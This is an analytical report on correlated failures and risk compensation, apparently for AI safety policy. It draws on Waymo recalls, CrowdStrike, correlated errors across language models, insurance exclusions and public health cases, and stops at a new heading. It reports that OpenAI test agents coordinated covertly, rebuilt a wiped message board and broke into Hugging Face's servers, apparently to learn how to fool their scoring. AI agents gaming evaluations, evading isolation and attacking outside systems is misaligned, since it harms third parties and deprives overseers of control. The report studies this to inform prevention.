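A stalled car that nobody hits adds nothing to the crash rate, even if it holds up an ambulance. The Verge Today describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report. China's Apollo Go had a larger failure in Wuhan that April. Its driverless taxis stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed. Outsiders know little about it because the Chinese government does not publish crash data.

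### The freeway closures

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows most clearly how failures can cluster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 occasions, all on three dates in the spring of 2026, when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars passed between the cones that closed a lane. Once one car had made a mistake at a scene, others running the same software were likely to make it too.

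Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April and May incidents. In June it updated the software to better recognise construction zones and slow down near them, and began to return to freeways. In November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November, until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present.

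Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still paused freeway rides in its other markets.

The 82% figure excludes freeways, so it cannot show that the ban makes passengers less safe there by pushing them into cars with human drivers. That argument may hold on city streets. The department also had a reason to act before anyone was hurt. Several cars entering the same work zone could hit a whole crew in one night, and an average over millions of uneventful miles would have given no warning. Haddon's list allows such early action, which a count of injuries could not have prompted.

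### How repairs spread

The same connection that spreads a software fault to every car can also deliver the repair. Waymo noticed the first school bus incident on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The corrected software reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo had decided to classify the update as a recall. The construction zone update reached 3,871 cars in two weeks. The Takata airbag recall, by comparison, was still unfinished after about six years, because owners had to bring in their cars.

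Waymo can also reduce a danger before it has a repair. In 2026 it found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. Keeping cars away from floods is an example of Haddon's strategy of separation, and it works whether or not engineers understand why the software fails to stop.

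A repair delivered quickly can still be wrong. The June update reached every car, yet Waymos drove into a closed freeway again five months later. The school bus incidents also continued after the December 2025 recall, according to The Verge Today. In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and at the end of the month one of the recalls still had no fix.

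Waymo's slow step is finding out whether a repair works, whereas for carmakers of the 1970s it was getting a proven device onto the road. A fault that occurs on three days in two months may not recur for a long time even if the repair is bad, so Waymo could mistake a summer without incidents for success. It can recreate roadworks in simulation and on test tracks, but this helps only with the kinds of closure its engineers think to include.

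### A combined framework from 2019

Some injury researchers had expected failures outside the designers' assumptions. In 2019, a proposal in the journal *Injury Prevention* combined the Haddon matrix with psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In Reason's model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The proposal, which covered cars that drive themselves without supervision, kept Haddon's three phases but replaced the columns of his table with six layers: the human, the car's software, its hardware, the communications network, the roads and signals, and the social environment. Each cell would hold a safeguard, and if one was missing, another layer might make up for it. Planners would use the table to think of dangerous situations and test them before the cars went on sale.

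The researchers based their warning on the history of airbags. Designers had assumed that passengers would be the size of an adult man and sit upright, and early airbags killed children and short women in the front seat. Carmakers kept installing these airbags until research established the pattern. The researchers feared that designers of driverless cars would also discover their mistaken assumptions only after people had died.

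Much of the framework has held up well. Giving software its own layer was a good choice, because the school bus and construction zone faults were both in software and the hardware worked. The June 2026 repair also used several layers. Waymo changed the software, improved the cars' information about planned closures, and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that entered one. But the cars returned to a closed freeway in November, which shows that holes in several layers can still line up.

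The San Francisco power cut exposed a weakness in the framework. Traffic lights and remote staff belong to different layers, so each should cover for the other, but the power cut put out the lights and overloaded the staff at the same time. The proposal mentioned that layers depend on one another. Even so, a planner filling in its table could easily count the lights and the staff as two separate safeguards, when a power cut would leave neither.

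Some of the paper's expectations now look dated. It left users to install software updates, but Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, which is why repairs spread so fast. It also warned of attacks on the communications network, but none of the school bus, construction zone and power cut failures involved an attacker. Testing before release missed the school bus fault. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars on real streets, much in line with the incremental method, and was lucky that no child was hit first.

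The researchers also wanted national crash databases to record software updates and the conditions in which each car was designed to drive. NHTSA has required driverless car companies to report crashes since 2021, but not the miles their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that this reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Without the miles driven on each software release, outsiders cannot tell whether a new version crashes less often than the one it replaced.

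## What changes when many AI systems fail together?

By November 2026, a fault in Waymo's shared software could affect about 4,500 cars. A fault in a popular language model could have much wider effects, because thousands of unrelated companies have built the same few models into hiring, lending, health care and customer service. The average number of failures per year might be no higher than if every company had written its own software, but the failures would happen together, which makes the yearly count much less informative.

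### Why independence makes totals predictable

Suppose 10,000 AI systems are in use and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, 10 will fail each year, whether or not the systems affect one another. The spread around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two systems' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two systems always fail together.

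Statisticians measure the spread with the variance, whose square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical year falls from the average. With *N* systems and a yearly failure chance *p*, each system contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Each pair of systems adds another 2ρ*p*(1 − *p*), and there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. The sum is:

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

| Correlation | Average failures per year | Standard deviation | What the record might look like |
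|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Between 4 and 16 failures in nearly every year |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | No failures in nine years out of ten, and about 100 in the other |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No failures in 999 years out of 1,000, and 10,000 in the other |

When failures are independent, good luck in one place tends to offset bad luck in another. Even a tiny correlation undoes this when there are many systems, because every correlated pair adds to the variance of total failures, and 10,000 systems form almost 50 million pairs. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by watching two systems, but it makes that variance about 100 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

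Correlated failures are a serious problem for the incremental method because they make it harder to measure whether a safeguard works. If a safeguard halves the failure rate from 10 a year to 5 and failures are independent, researchers need about two and a half years of data from before the change and the same from after it to distinguish the effect from chance. At a correlation of 0.01, they need about 240 years of data from each period. If all the systems fail together, there is a 98% chance of seeing no failures in twenty years, so a clean record is very weak evidence of safety.

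### Shared holes in layered safeguards

Companies often deal with imperfect safeguards by stacking several, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, 0.1% of those cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses are cases that all three miss. Those cases make up 1% of the total. Each layer misses about 9.1% of the rest, so another 0.07% get through all three by coincidence. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer that misses the same shared cases would hardly help, whereas fixing the weakness that lets them through would stop more than nine-tenths of the failures.

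Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same conditions, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

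Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against each of seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions, including a sudden jump in capability, could make all three fail. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalized incorrectly from its training.

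Some combinations of safety methods looked better. Debate and representation engineering, for example, have only one clear weakness in common. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty. However, nobody has shown that debate works in practice for the most capable models.

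Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, without measuring any failures, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to a jump in capability might still fail on different tasks. Dung and Mai's table is a good reason not to multiply miss rates as if the techniques were independent, but it does not show how strongly their failures are correlated.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

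One narrow measure of shared failure is how often different language models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

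Comparing the models with random choice overstates how unusual their agreement is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

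Comparisons with people suggest that tempting answers do not fully explain why models make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three leading models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. To find how many independent votes such a panel is worth, statisticians divide its size by the same bracket that appears in the variance formula:

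effective votes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The comparable figure for people was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because with a correlation of 0.39, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Many of the models in these studies are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, which reduces the number of joint errors even if the correlation rises. The tests also show only that models get the same questions wrong. Such errors cause simultaneous harm when similar cases reach many systems, as happens in hiring.

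Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so error explains only part of the gap. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a much smaller chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

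### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers need more money in reserve when their customers' failures are correlated. Suppose 10,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover against a failure with a 0.1% yearly chance. Expected claims are $10 million a year, or $1,000 per customer. If failures are independent, an insurer with $20 million can pay its claims in nearly every year. If all the customers fail together, it needs $10 billion to pay them, even though expected claims are still $1,000 per customer.

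Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers have responded. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

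A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but some insurers may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expects adoption soon but says nobody will know its extent until policies come up for renewal. The broadest of the three standard exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, so adoption could affect cover for physical harm as well as for lawsuits over copyright or defamation.

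The exclusions are only indirect evidence that AI failures are correlated, because insurers also face a rapid rise in AI lawsuits, have little claims history for setting prices, and often cannot see how their customers use AI. In October 2026 John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, noted "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, but he too wanted to understand better how the risks add up across customers (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Anthropic, an AI developer, also warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

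Insurance matters for prevention because insurers have often made safety a condition of cover. CSIS fears that they will withdraw from covering AI instead. A few specialist insurers ask customers how they manage AI before covering them, but they limit cover to $25 million to $50 million per customer. For nuclear accidents and terrorism, governments eventually agreed to help cover the largest losses because private insurers would not cover them alone.

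### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software has already failed on many computers at once. CrowdStrike makes software that monitors computers for attacks, and it sends frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024, it released an update with 21 input fields for a program that expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the mismatch made the program read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows.

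Nadeau writes in *Recent CrowdStrike outage* that the outage affected nearly 8.5 million devices, or almost 1% of Microsoft systems worldwide. Communications of the ACM reports that hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes, and some emergency call centres were down for hours. The crashes were concentrated in organisations that had installed the same product on many of their machines. If 1% of the world's computers had crashed at random, a hospital with 1,000 machines would have lost about ten, and its staff could have used the others.

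CrowdStrike had little warning from the update's history, because it had stress-tested the new feature and released four updates of the same kind in March and April without trouble. Those releases count as only four trials of its update process, regardless of how many computers received them. After four successes in a row, the chance of failure for each release could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

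A second safeguard, the program CrowdStrike used to check updates before release, failed. According to TechTarget, the program had its own flaw and passed the faulty file. The company soon withdrew the update, but many users' computers had already crashed. About 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

### The attack on Hugging Face

CrowdStrike's customers knew that they ran the same software, but a company may not know that its AI agents are connected. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on separate tasks to test how well its models could hack. In July 2026, it found that agents it had intended to keep apart had been working together.

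METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its servers and obtained some private data.

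Part of the explanation is a shared cause. Many of the AI agents had received impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

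The other part is contagion, in which one failure makes the next more likely. An AI agent that made a discovery could pass it to hundreds of others. METR found that the group reached milestones no member could have reached alone, partly because some AI agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Even a careful estimate of the correlation made while the AI agents were apart would have missed what they did once in contact.

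OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw AI agents leaving messages for one another during training. In early July, other staff dealt with a related security problem without realising what the messages meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the main attack.

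Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. METR warns that these tools were often unreliable and that the data missed a small part of the activity, so the totals are approximate. But OpenAI's own account supports the central finding. Most of the tens of thousands of AI agents did not take part, so copies of similar models do not always act alike.

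### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to another before anyone can step in.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water the reactor needed. Each fault was minor, but together they led to a partial meltdown.

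Perrow also thought extra safeguards could make matters worse, because each one adds parts and connections. CrowdStrike's product, itself a safeguard against attacks, is a good example. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems, because tight coupling requires central control and well-drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Each incident matches half of his theory. CrowdStrike's error was simple, but the update spread so fast that customers had no time to react. The Hugging Face attack developed over several days, which left time to intervene, but the people who could have stopped it did not understand what was happening. A slower rollout would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, while stopping the Hugging Face attack required OpenAI to recognise the communication earlier.

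Other researchers have objected that some complex, tightly coupled operations, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, have very few accidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power, which corresponds to the first of Haddon's strategies, but he would have kept chemical plants and air travel and made them safer.

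### Limiting how far a failure spreads

The simplest way to make systems less likely to fail together is to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike now sends updates to successive groups of computers and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

This works well for faults that appear right away, but rare faults can be missed. Suppose a new version causes each system to fail once in 1,000 weeks on average, and a company tries it on 100 systems for a week. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the company would see nothing wrong and release the version to all 10,000 systems, which would then have about ten failures a week. A longer trial would make rare faults easier to catch, but delaying a security update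 leaves computers open to attack.

Using several suppliers protects against one supplier's bad update. About 99% of Microsoft systems were unaffected by the CrowdStrike outage because they did not receive the faulty file. Using several suppliers is less effective against mistakes that their models share. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised the agreement between two models' errors by only two to seven percentage points, so switching developers reduces that agreement only slightly.

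Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem for pairs of models that check the same claims. If the two wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26 and 4.2% at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal signals. Mixing families helped little in their experiments. It lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the individual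 models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

Majority votes have a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it. Panels can still help in other settings. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat each of its members.

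A shut-off mechanism can stop a failure that has already begun. After the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. It later isolated the model behind most of the attack, delayed other training and set stricter limits on internet access. These steps depended on someone noticing the problem, and by the time someone did, the attack on Hugging Face was over. Shutting down a widely used model would also cut off all its users at once, much as the CrowdStrike outage did. To be resilient to such a shutdown, hospitals and emergency services need a way to work without the model.

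Recalls of shared software can be fast, as Waymo's were, but only if the machines running it still work well enough to receive the correction. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not receive one.

### Contaminated batches and epidemics

Public health workers have long dealt with contaminated food, water and medicines that harm many people at once. In April 1955, some batches of the new polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

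Within days of the first reports, without waiting for a change in the yearly polio figures, officials noticed that the victims had received vaccine from the same manufacturer, Cutter. The company withdrew its product, and the government briefly suspended the whole vaccination programme and tightened the safety tests before resuming. When many injuries share a cause, the harm is larger, but the cause can be easier to find because investigators can look for what the victims have in common.

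The same approach could work for AI if incident reports recorded the exact model and version in use, as the equivalent of a batch number. Ten reports of wrong medical advice from "a chatbot" would be hard to connect, but if all ten named the same version, released the week before, investigators would know to examine it first. This method needs only a handful of cases, so it can work where comparing yearly totals would take centuries. It is less useful when a shared error never shows up as a cluster, as when several models wrongly reject the same job applicants.

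Epidemics add the problem of contagion, which epidemiologists describe with the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. If each case infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If each infects fewer than one on average, the outbreak dies out. Health workers can therefore end an epidemic without preventing every infection. They eradicated smallpox largely by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them.

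For AI agents, the corresponding aim would be to limit the channels through which one agent can influence others. This is harder than containing smallpox because agents can influence each other faster. About two weeks usually pass between one smallpox case and the next, which gives health workers time to trace contacts. On OpenAI's systems, more than 50 AI agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. No human team could trace contacts that quickly, so developers would have to set up the barriers before the tests begin and use automatic monitoring to detect any that fail.

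## What changes when the hazard responds to the safeguard?

When a hazard responds to a safeguard, the safeguard's first results can look better than its lasting effect. People who feel protected may take more risks, and people who intend harm may switch to another target or tool. An AI system may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The smallpox virus, by contrast, could not change its behaviour when health workers vaccinated the people around an infected person.

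### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had offset the benefit by taking more risks. This response is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

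Peltzman treated driving as a trade-off between safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Padding makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so driving fast becomes less dangerous for drivers and some will do more of it. Suppose padding cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers go faster and crash 25% more often. Their own risk of death stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But the padding doesn't protect pedestrians, and cars now hit them 25% more often.

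*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) points out that the theory doesn't predict how large the response will be, so Peltzman had to estimate it from American accident data for 1947 to 1972. He used a statistical model to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and compared this with the number who died. The totals showed no benefit. Fewer car occupants had died than expected, but more pedestrians had, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

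The result depends heavily on the model's forecast. If the engineers were right, a forecast only 17% too low would have hidden the whole benefit. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, with important factors missing. Other researchers soon reached different answers:

- Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited data that Peltzman had not considered and concluded that the standards did reduce deaths.
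- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the benefit of the devices was much larger.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on better data and found little or no compensation.

Peltzman later said in an interview that his study was "a primitive piece of work" and that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect, but Robertson also rejected his account of how drivers behave.

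Seat belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise when a law takes effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant rise. It also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated, perhaps partly because the most reckless drivers were the least likely to obey the law.

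*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. Most versions of the analysis found no increase in deaths among people outside the vehicle. A few found an increase, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so drivers could still be compensating slightly for seatbelts by taking more risks.

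The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, arguing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, so safety devices have no lasting effect unless they change the target. His supporters often cite Sweden, which switched to driving on the right in 1967. Traffic deaths fell sharply while drivers were nervous and returned to their old level within about a year. But in the United States, traffic deaths per person fell by more than 40% between 1960 and 2019, which is hard to explain if people always restore the same risk.

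People probably compensate more for some safeguards than for others. James Hedlund suggested in a lecture named after Haddon that people compensate more when they notice a safeguard, feel its effect, have something to gain from taking risks and are free to do so. Most drivers don't know whether their steering column will collapse in a crash, so they have little reason to drive differently because of it. Racing drivers know their equipment well and can win by going faster. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) cites a study that found that making head and neck restraints compulsory in American stock car racing almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race.

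### Anti-lock brakes

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, so that the car slides and can't be steered. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the pressure many times a second. They performed very well on test tracks but much less well on real roads.

In the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had similar crash rates overall. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways the drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most, but taxi drivers may compensate more than other people because they earn more by finishing trips quickly.

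*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that neither anti-lock brakes nor airbags had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The paper suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, but the study was too small to show that they had. The sample contained only 16 crashes with an evident injury or worse. By the rule of thumb used earlier for car safety devices, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 180 injuries in the unprotected group alone. The paper's best estimate was that airbags cut such injuries by about 20%, but the margin of error included both a large benefit and an increase.

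NHTSA studied whether drivers on public roads in Ohio compensated for anti-lock brakes by driving faster. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars with a laser gun, filmed their number plates and looked up which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded, partly from their other experiments, that drivers do not compensate for anti-lock brakes in ordinary driving. However, drivers can take risks in ways other than driving faster, and Winston and colleagues cite a study in which taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely.

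Kahane and Dang's *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), an NHTSA evaluation, found that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. In cars, they cut fatal collisions with pedestrians by 13% but increased fatal run-off-road crashes by 9%. They were still worth having because they reduced crashes overall by 6%.

The increase in run-off-road crashes had been 28% in the early 1990s, before a public campaign taught drivers to keep firm pressure on the pedal. This suggests that drivers' misunderstanding of antilock brakes caused some of the harm, but Kahane and Dang could not explain the rest. Electronic stability control later cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%, so a car with both antilock brakes and stability control had about 30% fewer such crashes than a car with neither (1 − 1.09 × 0.64). As with Haddon's example of pasteurisation, people could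 reduce the harm without fully understanding its cause.

### Could safer AI lead developers to take more risk?

A formal argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for debate about how to do the most good, applies Peltzman's reasoning to AI developers. If safety research makes each level of capability less dangerous, developers may respond by building more capable systems.

In the model, a single developer chooses a capability level *C* after others have done an amount of safety work *S*. The system then either causes a catastrophe or does not. One version of the model gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe as e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth *C* + *k* to the developer, where *k* is how much better life without the AI system is than a catastrophe. The catastrophe itself is worth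 zero. The developer therefore tries to maximise:

expected value = (*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

A small increase in capability raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer does best where these proportions are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. When *k* is 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the developer's best choice of capability from 1 to 3.

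| | Capability | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra safety work | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| After it, if capability stays the same | 1 | 78% | 1.56 |
| After it, if the developer chooses again | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |

Doubling the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the developer is rational and knows the risks. Overestimating the safeguards raises the risk further. If safety work is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, the developer would choose a capability of 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 22%.

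Early aviation partly followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so fewer people would die in crashes. Later safety work made flying much less dangerous, because passengers had little to gain from faster or more reckless flights.

The argument depends on a similar assumption about AI, that more capability always brings the developer more value. If nothing above a capability of 3 were useful or possible, doubling safety work again, from 4 to 8, would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47% to 69%. A legal limit on capability would have the same effect, much as a speed limit stops drivers from using better brakes to go faster.

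The argument also depends on safety concerns holding the developer back. A company that already builds the most capable system it can has no restraint to relax, so safety work makes its system safer. Developers do now show some restraint, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. If safeguards are why the company later released a similar system, it responded as predicted, though the release may still have been worth the risk. Nobody has measured how much developers compensate, and the post takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI.

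### OxyContin and household gas

Someone who intends harm, or who badly wants a dangerous product, has a stronger reason than most drivers to get around a safeguard. Two public health cases show how much the results can differ.

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that many people misused by crushing the pills. In August 2010, its maker replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but heroin deaths started to rise the following month, according to the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019). The rise was steeper in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. The economists estimated that for each opioid death that the new pills prevented, there was one more heroin death. Theodore Cicero and colleagues reported in 2012 that, among people they interviewed who had misused both versions, about a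 quarter had found a way round the new design and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Heroin was also spreading for other reasons, so the new pills were probably not the only cause of the rise.

Household gas made from coal contained carbon monoxide in Britain, and poisoning by this gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Suppliers then moved to less poisonous gas, mainly because it was cheaper, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) reported that total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 between 1963 and 1975, while suicides continued to rise in most other European countries.

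If everyone who would have used gas had turned to another method, the total number of suicides would have stayed about the same. It fell by about 2,000, compared with roughly 2,300 gas suicides in 1963, so suicides by other methods did not replace most of the gas suicides, unless something else lowered the total at the same time.

A simple calculation helps to compare the cases. Let *m* be the share of people who switch to a substitute after a safeguard blocks the original hazard, and *r* the danger of the substitute relative to the original. Then:

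harm afterwards ÷ harm before = *m* × *r*

If half the people switch to something twice as dangerous, the safeguard achieves nothing. For household gas, the share who switched (*m*) was low. Gas had been available in almost every home, and a suicidal crisis often passes, so removing the gas gave many people time to recover. For opioid pills, *m* was high because addiction lasts longer and dealers had a financial reason to offer a replacement. The relative danger of the replacement (*r*) was also high, because heroin of unknown strength was more dangerous than a pill with a fixed dose.

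The two cases also show why researchers should count harms beyond the one a safeguard targets. The new pills would have looked like a success in a study that measured only OxyContin misuse. Researchers noticed the problem because they also counted heroin deaths.

### AI-assisted fraud and hacking

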